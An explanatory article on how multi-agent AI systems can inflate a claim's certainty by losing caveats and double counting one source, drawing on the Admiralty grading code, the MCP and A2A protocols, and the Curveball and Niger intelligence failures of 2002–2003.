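# Message protocols for AI agents that keep provenance separate from asserted confidence

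## What agents tell each other and how confidence is laundered

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and reading the results. Many systems now combine several agents, such as one that searches, one that summarises and one that decides. Much of what these agents send one another is claims, and the receiving agent often has little besides the message to judge them by. Confidence laundering occurs when a claim comes to seem more certain as agents pass it on, without any new evidence. One way to prevent it is for messages to state where a claim came from (its provenance) separately from how certain it is said to be (its asserted confidence).

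Suppose a manufacturer buys a part from a single factory, and a trade journal reports that the factory has stopped production. Agent A reads the article and notes that the journal reports a stoppage, that nobody has confirmed it, and that the probability is about 0.70. Agent B summarises A's note as "the factory has stopped production". Agent C, searching separately, finds a web page that copies the article without naming the journal, and writes that a news page confirms the stoppage. Agent D receives all three messages and must decide whether to change supplier.

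### One article, counted three times

D's arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.50 means odds of 1:1, and 0.70 means odds of 7:3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then comes down to one multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

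The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the journal is right 70% of the time, meaning it reports a stoppage in 70% of cases where the factory has stopped and in 30% of cases where it has not. The ratio is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If D starts at even odds, the article moves D to odds of 7:3, a probability of 0.70, which is the figure in A's note.

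Now suppose D treats the three messages as independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated given whether the claim is true. It then multiplies by 7/3 once for each message, which gives odds of (7/3)³ = 343/27, about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 343/370, about 0.93.

That would be the correct answer if three journals, each as good as this one, had each sent a correspondent to the factory gate. Here there is one evidence root, the original from which all the later reports descend, and it is the journal's article. Once the article exists, B's summary and C's web page would read the same whether the machines were running or not. Their likelihood ratio, given the article, is 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. D should still be at 0.70. (Real cases are often less clean. Somebody at the copying site may have telephoned the factory before republishing, and the page would then add some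 evidence of its own, so dependence between reports comes in degrees.)

The even starting odds are only a convenience. If factories like this one are idle one week in twenty, D should start at odds of 1:19, and the same journal article raises it to only about 0.11. The table gives both cases.

| Reports D treats as independent | Likelihood ratio applied | Probability from even odds | Probability from 1:19 |
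|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/3 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 49/9 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 343/27 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The difference between 0.70 and 0.93 can change the decision. If switching suppliers costs $80,000 and staying with a factory that has stopped costs $100,000, D should switch only when the probability of a stoppage is above 0.80. At 0.70, the expected cost of staying is $70,000, so D stays. At 0.93, it appears to be about $93,000, so D switches.

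The inflated figure also makes telephoning the factory look less worthwhile to D, although that is the one step that could expose the inflation. If the call settles the matter, D pays for a new supplier only when the factory really has stopped. At 0.70, this lowers the average cost from $70,000 to $56,000, so the call is worth up to $14,000. At 0.93, the same calculation gives a value of only about $5,800.

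### A lost doubt and a repeated root

Two separate things went wrong between the article and agent D. B's summary left out a doubt that A had noted. D also received information through A, B and C, with no way to tell that it all came from one article.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace the loss of doubt in chains of agents to the form in which agents hand over their work. An agent may weigh several answers before choosing, but it passes on only a single answer, a search query or a filled-in field, so a near-tie between two options can produce exactly the same output as a confident choice. A might have hesitated between "the factory has stopped" and "one production line has stopped", and a reader of B's sentence could not tell. The next agent can still look for weak spots in what it receives, but Shi and colleagues point out that it is then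 guessing at the risk afresh, because the original hesitation was not passed on.

A human author who hedges a claim still knows the next day that it was hedged. The blog post *Trust Laundering* (2026) observes that a group of agents lacks this protection, because the third agent sees only the second agent's version of the claim, not the first agent's hedged wording.

In a network where paths divide and rejoin, one source's claim can arrive by several routes and be mistaken for independent confirmation. This is called circular reporting, and the resulting arithmetic error is called double counting. The essay *Your Pipeline Is Laundering* describes a software project in which one agent makes a mistaken assumption, a second writes a component based on it, a third writes tests against that component, and a fourth writes the documentation. A human reviewer then finds that the code, tests and documentation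 all agree, because they all derive from the same mistake.

D needs to know both the root of the claim and the strength of the evidence, because fixing one fault leaves the other in place. Suppose B and C had repeated A's caveat and its figure of 0.70 exactly. D would have three messages, each at 0.70, and would still compute 0.93 unless something in them pointed to the shared article. Now suppose D knows that all three go back to one article, but has only B's unqualified sentence to show how strong the evidence is. If D reads an unqualified statement as 0.95, it updates once and ends at 0.95, which is higher than the 0.93 it would have reached by double counting.

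No agent in the example lied. B's job was to write something short, and C did find a web page that reported a stoppage. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) reports tests with no dishonest agents, in which ordinary summarisers lost a claim's "unverified" status in 10–13% of outputs and ordinary memory-compression steps lost it in 36–90%.

Several writers used the laundering metaphor within a few months of each other, and it is unclear who used it first. *Trust Laundering* dates from March 2026. *Your Pipeline Is Laundering*, from late May, has "confidence laundering" in its web address but only "laundering" in its text. In June, Shi and colleagues defined "confidence laundering" as packaging a fragile upstream decision as clean output, which makes it easier to over-trust. That definition covers the lost doubt but not the repeated root, so it is narrower than the sense given at the start of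 this section. Hu uses "verification-status laundering" for cases where the fact that nobody has checked a claim gets lost. *The Invisible Handshake*, an undated United Nations University article, uses "intellectual laundering" for people carrying text from one AI system to another, with context shrinking and confidence growing at each transfer.

### Four things D would want to know

"How much should D trust this?" runs together four questions that have different answers in the factory case.

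Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what agents did to it on the way. For B's message, the record would show that A read an article in the trade journal and made a note of it, which B then shortened. This record can be complete and correct even if the claim is false and the factory is running at full capacity.

Source reliability is how far a source's record and access justify trusting it, regardless of what it says now. The journal's reliability would be the same for any other article of this kind. Someone could estimate it by counting how many of the journal's past reports of stoppages turned out right and checking whether it has anyone near the factory. The 70% in the calculation is such an estimate.

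Information credibility is how likely this claim is to be true, judged on its content and on other evidence. If a lorry from the factory delivered parts to the manufacturer this morning, the claim becomes less credible, though the journal's record hasn't changed. If the factory's owner filed for insolvency last week, the claim becomes more credible.

Asserted confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that an agent states. A stated 0.70. B stated no number, but its unqualified sentence reads as near-certainty. C wrote "confirms", a strong word, although it was relying on a copied claim. Asserted confidence is a fact about the message, so D can record it accurately without accepting it.

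Confusing provenance with confidence leads to recognisable errors. D might take C's firm wording as a sign that C had a good source, or it might accept a claim because of the journal's reputation even though this morning's delivery has already contradicted it. *Trust Laundering* also warns against treating a long provenance record as a strong one, because ten citations of a claim may be one weak statement that ten agents repeated. Intelligence agencies have long graded source reliability and information credibility separately, under the Admiralty code.

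### What A2A and MCP carry today

Two open standards now carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A server offers a tool, such as a web search, and the agent's own software, the client, calls the tool and receives a result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. In the factory case, C might fetch the copied page over MCP and report to D over A2A.

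MCP versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The next release has a target date of 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated on 16 November. The main change in the July version, according to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), was to drop sessions, so each request is now sent independently, with its protocol version and the client's identity attached. Because the protocol no longer links one call to the next, the messages themselves have to include any history that matters to a result.

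Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a tool result may hold text, images, audio, links to documents, whole documents, and structured data such as a list of named fields. A server can annotate the content with its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. The priority is a number such as 0.9 that rates how important the content is, though a careless reader could take it for the probability that the content is true. Most developers have not adopted these annotations, and the roadmap raises the possibility of dropping them. A server should also put its own name on each result, but Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types* describes that name as "self-reported and unverified" and restricts it to display, logging and debugging.

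MCP provides for one check on content. A tool can publish a schema that describes the fields its structured results must have, and the client should test each result against it. The test catches a missing field or a word where a number should be, but it also passes a result whose "status" field wrongly reads "stopped". Shi and colleagues count this as one way laundering happens, because a neatly filled field looks as though somebody has validated its contents.

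A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, on 12 March 2026, and MuleSoft's software still supported version 1.0.0 in a release of 2 November, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), lists the protocol's four main objects: the agent card (who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it), the task, the message and the artifact, which is whatever the task produced. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. D would see C's card, the state of the task and the finished answer, but not C's tools, memory or plan, or the fact that C had read a copy.

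An owner can cryptographically sign an agent's card so that D can detect any tampering with it. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature doesn't establish whether the organisation holding the key deserves D's trust. The card's signature also doesn't cover what the agent later writes about a factory.

So neither protocol gives D an independent way to check C's statement. Both let C include a link, but if D opened it, D would find a page that agrees with C and does not mention the journal. If both agents belonged to one company, D's operators could at least read C's logs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, expect agents to deal increasingly with agents from other organisations, where no single organisation's controls cover the whole exchange.

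The gap extends beyond these two standards. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine protocols along five dimensions: whom an agent talks to, the kind of content, how far the protocol keeps track of an interaction, how agents find one another, and how flexible the message formats are. None of the five covers where a claim came from or how certain the sender is of it. The paper also describes two languages for software agents from before the era of language models. KQML, from the early 1990s, labelled each message with an operation such as "ask" or "tell", and its successor, FIPA ACL, added a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content. D would learn from a "tell" with a named sender who was speaking and that the message was an assertion, but would still have to ask how the sender knew.

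MCP and A2A both accept structured data that developers define themselves. Developers can therefore add fields for provenance and confidence without waiting for a new version of either protocol, as long as the agents at both ends interpret the fields the same way.

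## How intelligence agencies grade sources and claims separately

The Admiralty code grades a report's source with a letter and its information with a number. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division, a branch of the Admiralty, developed the code during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who worked in the division, wrote in a 1977 memoir that its director, John Godfrey, devised the code. NATO and the US Army later adopted it, and NATO's present version appears in the 2016 edition of AJP-2.1, its doctrine on intelligence procedures.

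One person often grades a report and another uses it. An officer who knows the source might write "B2" on the report, and an analyst who has never heard of the source has to decide from that grade how far to rely on the text. The table gives NATO's labels, with descriptions adapted from the scales in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024). Letters and numbers in the same row are unrelated.

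| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a record without failures | 1 | Completely credible (older label: "confirmed"): independent sources also report it |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and a mostly good record | 2 | Probably true: no confirmation, but it fits the other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, with some good reports in the past | 3 | Possibly true: no confirmation, and it fits some of the other information |
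| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, with some good reports in the past | 4 | Doubtful: no confirmation; possible, but there is no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of bad information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 come last in the table but are not the worst grades. An E source has a history of bad information, whereas an F source has no history that the officer knows of. A report from an E source is worth little because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio for an F source is unknown, and a few checks on its past reports might show that it is high. Similarly, an older NATO standard, in an extract posted by Dragos, reserves 6 for a new item that officers cannot compare with anything the target is known to do. A claim that contradicts the target's established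 pattern gets a 5.

### Grading the factory report

In the factory case, the letter should describe the trade journal, since agent D's three messages all go back to its article. The journal has been right about stoppages 70% of the time. That is a mostly good record, so it gets a B, although an officer who expects more of a trade journal could defend a C.

To choose the number, the officer ignores the journal's record and looks at other evidence about the claim. If there is none, the number could be 4 or 6, and it is hard to say which, since 4 covers a possible claim on a subject with no other information and 6 covers a claim that nobody has any basis for judging. An insolvency filing by the factory's owner would raise the claim to 3 or 2. A delivery from the factory this morning would lower it to 5, making the full grade B5, which means that the journal is usually reliable but probably wrong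 this time.

Agencies use two scales so that they can record combinations like B5, where a good source makes an unlikely claim. A poor source can also make a likely claim. If an anonymous account with a history of false rumours reported the stoppage in the week of the insolvency filing, its report would be graded E2. A single merged scale might rate both reports "medium", even though they call for different responses. For the B5 report, it makes sense to ask the journal what its correspondent saw. The E2 claim is already likely, so it is more useful to look for a better source.

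The two grades also change for different reasons. If the manufacturer learns that the journal invented its factory visits, an officer can lower the letter grade on every report that came from the journal. To make the same correction to a merged score, the officer would need to know how much of the score was due to the journal.

A web page might then copy the article without naming the journal. Nobody has used the site before, so its grade as a source is F. The older NATO standard gives a 1 to information that comes from a different source than the existing information on the same subject. The website appears to be a different source from the trade journal, so an officer in a hurry could raise the report's number to 1, and the analyst would receive a B1 report that deserved B3.

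### The trouble with "confirmed"

Grades 2 to 5 describe how well a claim fits with other information. Grade 1 also requires that another source has reported the same thing. A routine claim that fits everything known about the factory therefore can't be graded 1 until a second source repeats it. If a few sources confirm one another on something highly improbable, the claim has no obvious grade. Samet (1975) raised this problem for the US Army in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, noting that it is unclear whether a 1 should outrank a 2 in such cases.

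An officer also can't give a 1 correctly without knowing where the confirming reports came from. The Army's 1971 manual used the label "Confirmed by other sources", while Icard's description specifies independent sources. Adding "independent" is an improvement, but it doesn't help an officer who can't tell that the web page is a copy. The analyst can't catch the mistake later either, because the code can't include the names of the confirming sources. Western agencies made this kind of error with reports on Iraq's supposed weapons before the 2003 war.

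### What officers do with the two scales

NATO's rule is that reliability and credibility "must be considered independently of each other". The best-known field evidence comes from Baker, McKendry and Mace, who collected ratings from US Army field exercises in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the 695 rated reports for which Icard gives counts, 608 (87%) had a reliability letter and a credibility number that matched in rank, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone accounted for 518, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

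The 87% is weaker evidence against the officers than it looks. "Independently" can mean that an officer should judge the source without looking at the claim, and the claim without looking at the source. It can also mean that the two grades should be statistically unrelated, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. Careful officers could follow the first rule and still produce matching grades, because reliable sources do tend to supply true information. (Someone who weighs and measures a class of children separately will still find that the taller ones are mostly heavier.)

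The concentration of grades at B2 is harder to excuse, because an analyst learns very little from a grade if three quarters of all reports carry it. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, have suggested that B2 is a safe choice for the officer because it presents the report as useful without sounding overconfident or uncritical.

Samet tested interpretation directly in an experiment with 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. They completed the same tasks in two sessions two weeks apart. Another 12 attended both sessions, but Samet excluded them because their answers were incoherent.

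In one task, each captain compared 100 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report said the enemy would attack camp X and the other said camp Y. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain mostly chose the report with the better letter in both sessions.

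In another task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two grades, and estimated it from the other. Ten of the 37 (27%) treated the scales as statistically unrelated and gave all six possible grades the same chance. The other 27 expected the grades to match. They also seem to have treated F ("cannot be judged") as a bad mark. For a report from an F source, they gave a 5 ("improbable") an average chance of 0.21, against 0.09 for a 1. This suggests that officers tend to treat F as "poor" in practice, though the captains were guessing how other officers would grade and may not have misread F themselves.

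Samet then asked for the probability that a report with each pair of grades was true. The table shows some of the averages.

| Number | A source | B source | E source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Dropping two letters had about the same effect as dropping one number. When the copied web page falsely confirms the claim and turns B3 into B1, the average captain's estimate in the table rises from 0.67 to 0.92. That is close to agent D's jump from 0.70 to 0.93 after counting one article three times.

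These averages hide a lot of disagreement. The captains ranked the combinations in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains. But when Samet asked about single grades, their probabilities for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. In the earlier example, with an $80,000 change of supplier and a $100,000 loss, two captains at opposite ends of that range would be on different sides of the decision, or at least one would be exactly at the threshold.

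The captains' answers also show that it is unclear whether the number already takes the source into account. Samet defines it as the probability that the claim is true in light of all *other* available information. If "other" leaves out the source, an analyst should combine the number with the letter. If the officer has already considered the source, the analyst should ignore the letter, and A1 and E1 should mean the same thing, but the captains put A1 at 0.96 and E1 at 0.75.

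The difference matters when analysts multiply the figures. Suppose the insolvency filing alone puts the probability of a stoppage at 0.60, or odds of 3:2. The journal's article, with its likelihood ratio of 7/3, raises the odds to 7:2, a probability of 0.78. An officer could reasonably report either 0.60 or 0.78 as the claim's credibility. If the officer reports 0.78 and the analyst then applies the journal's record again, that one source is counted twice within a single message, and the odds become 49:6, a probability of 0.89.

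*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and then 175 members of the public. Participants saw combinations of grades such as A1, A5 and E1, with no report attached, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. Both grades affected the ratings, about equally on most questions. The analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, in line with Samet's result, but showed no such preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3.

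The exception was the question of how trustworthy the information would be. There the analysts preferred the better letter in all three comparisons, even though the letter grades the source and not the information. So the weight people give each grade depends partly on the question's wording. Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains may have relied on the number because they had a concrete report of an attack on a camp to think about.

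It is less clear whether people struggle when the two grades disagree. Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts were less consistent when they judged pairs like A5 twice than when they judged pairs like A1 twice. Kelly and colleagues found that the earlier measure of error favoured judgments near the ends of the scale, where A1 and E5 tend to fall. With a different measure, answers were most consistent for pairs in partial disagreement, such as A3, in both the new data and the 2023 data. They call the evidence inconclusive, and it gives designers no strong reason to hide conflicting grades from readers.

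### One grade or two

Samet recommended replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale, and 24 said they could not truly judge the source and the information separately. Samet still wanted agencies to keep a separate running record of each source's reliability, possibly broken down by type of information. An analyst who knew nothing about a claim except who made it could fall back on that record.

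Irwin and Mandel criticise the criteria as vague. Officers have no agreed threshold for "usually reliable", so the code hides a personal judgment without guiding it. In a 2019 article, they propose that officers state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, that collectors and analysts work together, and that someone revisit the judgment when new information arrives. They also offer a list of questions for officers to work through, but such aids may not help. In a follow-up to the 1968 field study, a flow chart of simple questions didn't improve officers' ratings. Those officers departed from their school's answers about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on credibility.

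Icard keeps both dimensions but makes them unequal. In Icard's logic, an officer first ranks the claim's plausibility, then adjusts that ranking for the source's reliability. Icard also argues that people tend to sort the verbal grades into three levels instead of six, and develops a three-by-three version. Kelly and colleagues call for experiments that compare the code with alternatives of this kind. The evidence that the code works badly is currently much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

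### American rules on sources and confidence

The grades accompany raw reports. The finished assessments that analysts write for policymakers follow different rules, which in the United States are the Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the analytic standards in ICD 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and conclusions. In the factory case, the information is that the journal published a story, and the statement that the factory has stopped is a judgment. The summarising agent presented that judgment as information when it left out the journal.

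American analysts also separate the probability of an event from their confidence in the judgment, meaning how well founded it is. Official guidance advises them to assign the two independently. Kelly and colleagues object that this can't work fully, because a probability near 0 or 1 limits how unsure the analyst can be. Arithmetic supports them. If an analyst is torn between several probabilities whose weighted average is 0.99, at most 2% of the weight can lie on figures of 0.50 or below, which leaves little room for "low confidence". If the average is 0.50, confidence can be high or low, because the analyst may know that the odds are even or may know nothing about the matter.

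ICD 206, the 2015 directive on sourcing, requires analysts to cite sources in a way that lets readers find and retrieve the originals, as pangearesearch notes in *Show Your Work*. The Admiralty code has no equivalent requirement. With the originals, readers can check the analyst's interpretation and look for context the analyst left out. Under this rule, agent D would have received a reference to the journal's article with the first message, but it would still have needed the searching agent or someone else to discover that the web page came from the same article.

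### Separate fields in threat-intelligence software

Companies and governments exchange reports about hackers and malicious software, much of it already in machine-readable form. OpenCTI, a platform for storing these reports, records reliability and confidence separately. According to OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence*, users assign reliability to an author, which may be an organisation, a person or a system, by default on the Admiralty code's A to F scale. Confidence is a number from 0 to 100 assigned to an individual item, such as a report or a sighting of an attack. The platform displays both together, and users can filter items by their author's reliability.

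A report often reaches a team through a commercial provider that didn't write it. OpenCTI therefore lets users record a reliability on the report itself, to describe the original author. This partly answers whose reliability letter belongs on a message that has been relayed several times. Agent D could grade the journal and the agent that passed on its story separately, though a longer chain would need room for more than two grades.

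OpenCTI deliberately merged credibility into confidence because its developers judged that only mature, well-staffed teams could manage reliability and credibility as two full ratings, and that one simple confidence level was enough for most teams. The drawback is that the same confidence figure can mean different things, because users can choose between several sets of labels for the 0–100 range. One set is the Admiralty code's credibility scale. Another, called "Objective", runs from "Told" through "Induced" and "Deduced" to "Witnessed", with a separate value for "Cannot be judged".

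The second set of labels is useful, but it describes how someone came to know a thing, which is part of its provenance. The stoppage would be labelled "Told", because the manufacturer got the claim from the journal and hasn't checked it. The label doesn't establish how likely a claim is, since witnesses can be mistaken and secondhand claims can be almost certain. If both sets share a numeric field, one organisation may store a number to mean "probably true" and another may read it as "deduced".

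OpenCTI also lets administrators give each user, including the automated feeds that import data, a maximum confidence level. A user can't change or delete an item whose confidence is above that maximum, and when two levels could apply, the platform uses the lower one. This prevents a feed with a low maximum from overwriting a well-supported item. It doesn't stop a user with a high maximum from laundering confidence by copying a weak claim and entering it with a high confidence level.

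### What to copy and what to leave out

A designer of agent messages can copy the separate storage almost unchanged. A source's reliability belongs in a record about the source, which many messages can refer to and which changes when somebody checks the source's old reports. The figure for a claim belongs with the claim and changes when new evidence on it comes in. Samet's idea of a separate reliability for each type of information is also worth adopting, since a journal that is right about 70% of stoppages may be much worse on takeover rumours.

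An agent that can't judge a source's reliability should have to mark it F, "cannot be judged," and software should not convert that grade to a number. Converting F to 0 makes a new source look proven unreliable, and converting it to 50 makes the source look as if it has a known, middling record. If the field is left blank, the receiver can't tell whether the agent looked for a track record and found none or never looked.

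An agent protocol should leave out the top credibility grade. A message can instead list the evidence roots behind a claim, so that the receiver can compare the lists. In the factory case, all three lists should contain the same single article. Verbal grades are also a poor choice between agents from different organisations, because even 37 officers from one army course had widely different interpretations of "possibly true". If people want verbal grades, each one needs a fixed numerical range.

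Two further precautions follow from the experiments. First, the definition of the credibility figure has to state whether it already includes the source's reliability. Either choice can work, as long as the sender and receiver make the same one. Second, operators should look at which values agents send. If three quarters of messages carry the same pair of grades, as in the 1968 exercises, the fields are probably not helping anyone tell a strong report from a weak one.

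## How circular reporting misled intelligence agencies

In October 2002, less than six months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). They judged that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no significant stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

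Two American inquiries reconstructed who had told what to whom, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report to the president. Two of the claims they traced resemble the factory story. Almost all the agencies' information on mobile biological laboratories came from one man, and most of their information on a uranium deal with Niger came from one set of forged documents.

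### One engineer and a hundred reports

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had left Iraq and wanted asylum. In early 2000, American agencies learned that he was telling a foreign intelligence service about biological weapons plants that Iraq had made mobile to evade United Nations inspectors. The service was German, according to Los Angeles Times reporting listed in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*. He said that Iraq had built seven production units, that three of them had started work, and that he could identify six sites, according to the Iraq Survey Group's (2004) summary of his account.

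His account passed through three organisations before policymakers saw it. The foreign intelligence service questioned him and shared the results, but would not let American officers interview him. The Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of US military intelligence that handles human sources, turned this material into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Analysts at the CIA and elsewhere then used the reports to write assessments.

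Defense HUMINT did not try to check Curveball himself. Its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts had no access to Curveball either, so they could test only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. It was both, but a trained engineer can invent a story that passes that test. The analysts were using the credibility of his information, which the Admiralty code rates with a number, to judge his reliability as a source, which the code rates separately with a letter.

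The wording of the assessments became firmer over the next two years. In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested production, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production. In the NIE, the agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons, whereas in earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them.

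The NIE attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three others. The first of the others, an asylum seeker, described transportable facilities in June 2001 and withdrew the story in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and Defense HUMINT had already declared him a fabricator. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and most details about this source remain classified. Readers could not tell from that phrase that Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other three sources one each.

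Some of the support for Curveball's claims was circular because it came from Curveball himself. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 defended him partly on the ground that several allied services had judged him credible, but those services had based their judgment on his own reporting. After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers that the CIA presented as probable weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out components like the ones he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

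The same memorandum listed evidence that was independent of Curveball but had little bearing on the claim. Technical intelligence had confirmed that buildings he described existed, and American contractors had built his design and found that it worked. A CIA officer who doubted him objected that knowing a site proved only that he had been there. A former employee would describe the buildings correctly whether or not anyone was growing anthrax in them, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Satellite images from 2001 did bear directly on the claim, because they showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers took. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

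### Where the warnings stopped

Several people had reason to distrust Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims in a speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The table shows how their warnings moved through the CIA, according to the WMD Commission's reconstruction.

| Date | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official met Curveball and found him badly hung over and fluent in English, which the foreign service had said he didn't speak | CIA weapons analysts, informally; operations supervisors got it by email on 4 February 2003 |
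| Early 2001 | The foreign service called him "out of control" and could not locate him | CIA weapons analysts, but no analysts at other agencies |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service saw behaviour typical of fabricators, though it still officially backed his reports | CIA weapons analysts |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service handling him said privately that he might be a fabricator | Three CIA offices, by the account of the division chief who heard it |
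| 27 January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that nobody had been able to verify his information | CIA headquarters |

The Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders passed any of this to Powell. Witnesses disagree about where the warnings stopped. The division chief recalled telling the CIA's deputy director that Curveball might be a fabricator, and mentioning problems with the reporting to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet and the deputy director both denied this. The Commission did establish that criticism of Curveball grew less pointed as officials put it in writing and as it rose through the hierarchy. At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, for example, one officer argued that nobody should rely on him. The summary drafted the next day described an "exhaustive review" that had found him credible, and mentioned "legitimate questions" further down.

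The division chief also told the Commission that the autumn warning had seemed "no big deal" at the time. He assumed that other sources supported the biological weapons case and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". So he didn't know how much depended on the source he doubted, and policymakers relied on that source without knowing about the doubt.

The NIE made things worse by describing Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible." They apparently meant that his reporting was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take the word as a judgment of the man. Separate grades for the source and his reporting would have shown the difference, perhaps with an F for Curveball because nobody had been able to assess him.

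Better labels might not have been enough. The CIA's weapons analysts saw most of the warnings but kept believing Curveball because his story fitted what they already assumed about Iraq. The Commission puts that assumption first among the causes of the failure, ahead of the managers' mistakes.

### A retraction that left the report in use

A fabricator notice, or burn notice, is a formal warning that a source has made things up. In May 2002, Defense HUMINT issued one about the man from the Iraqi National Congress, who had reported that Iraq decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. But it did not recall his report or electronically attach the notice to it.

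An analyst who came across the report later therefore saw nothing wrong with it. To catch the problem, the analyst had to remember that a notice existed and recognise whose report this was, which was not always obvious from the text. By July 2002 the man's information was back in finished assessments, and from there it went into the NIE in October and Powell's speech in February 2003.

A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended two meetings where officials checked the speech. He raised no objection because he did not know that the information being discussed came from that source.

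Defense HUMINT later began reissuing a fabricator's reports with a warning attached. The warning helps anyone who opens the original report, but by then the report's content may be in a dozen other documents. The WMD Commission noted in 2005 that the agencies still had no system for tracking which assessments and briefings relied on which sources, so they could not find everything that a bad source had affected.

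Curveball's own reports took longer to withdraw. By the end of October 2003, investigators in Iraq had told their chief that Curveball had invented his story, and by January 2004 the CIA had travel records showing that he was abroad when he claimed to have been working on the programme. The CIA recalled the reports in May 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit its mistake were forced out of their jobs.

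### The Niger documents

The uranium claim reached Washington in three CIA reports, dated October 2001, February 2002 and March 2002, all based on information from one foreign intelligence service. According to the first, Niger was planning to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The second included the purportedly verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons a year, and CIA and military analysts found this report more impressive because it was more detailed. But forged documents can also be detailed, and the CIA did not know how the foreign service had obtained its information. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, doubted the claim from the start, mainly because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium mines.

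In February 2002, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to ask questions in Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contracts with rogue states during his time in office. He also said that in 1999 he had met an Iraqi delegation interested in "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the matter drop. INR thought his account supported its doubts, while a CIA reports officer thought it partly confirmed the original reports.

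They could disagree because the reporting contained two claims. The first was that Niger and Iraq had signed a contract in July 2000, and the former prime minister could say little about that because he had already left office. The second was that Iraq was interested in buying uranium, and his account was weak but separate evidence for that. Grouping both claims under "the Niger reporting" made evidence for the second seem to support the first.

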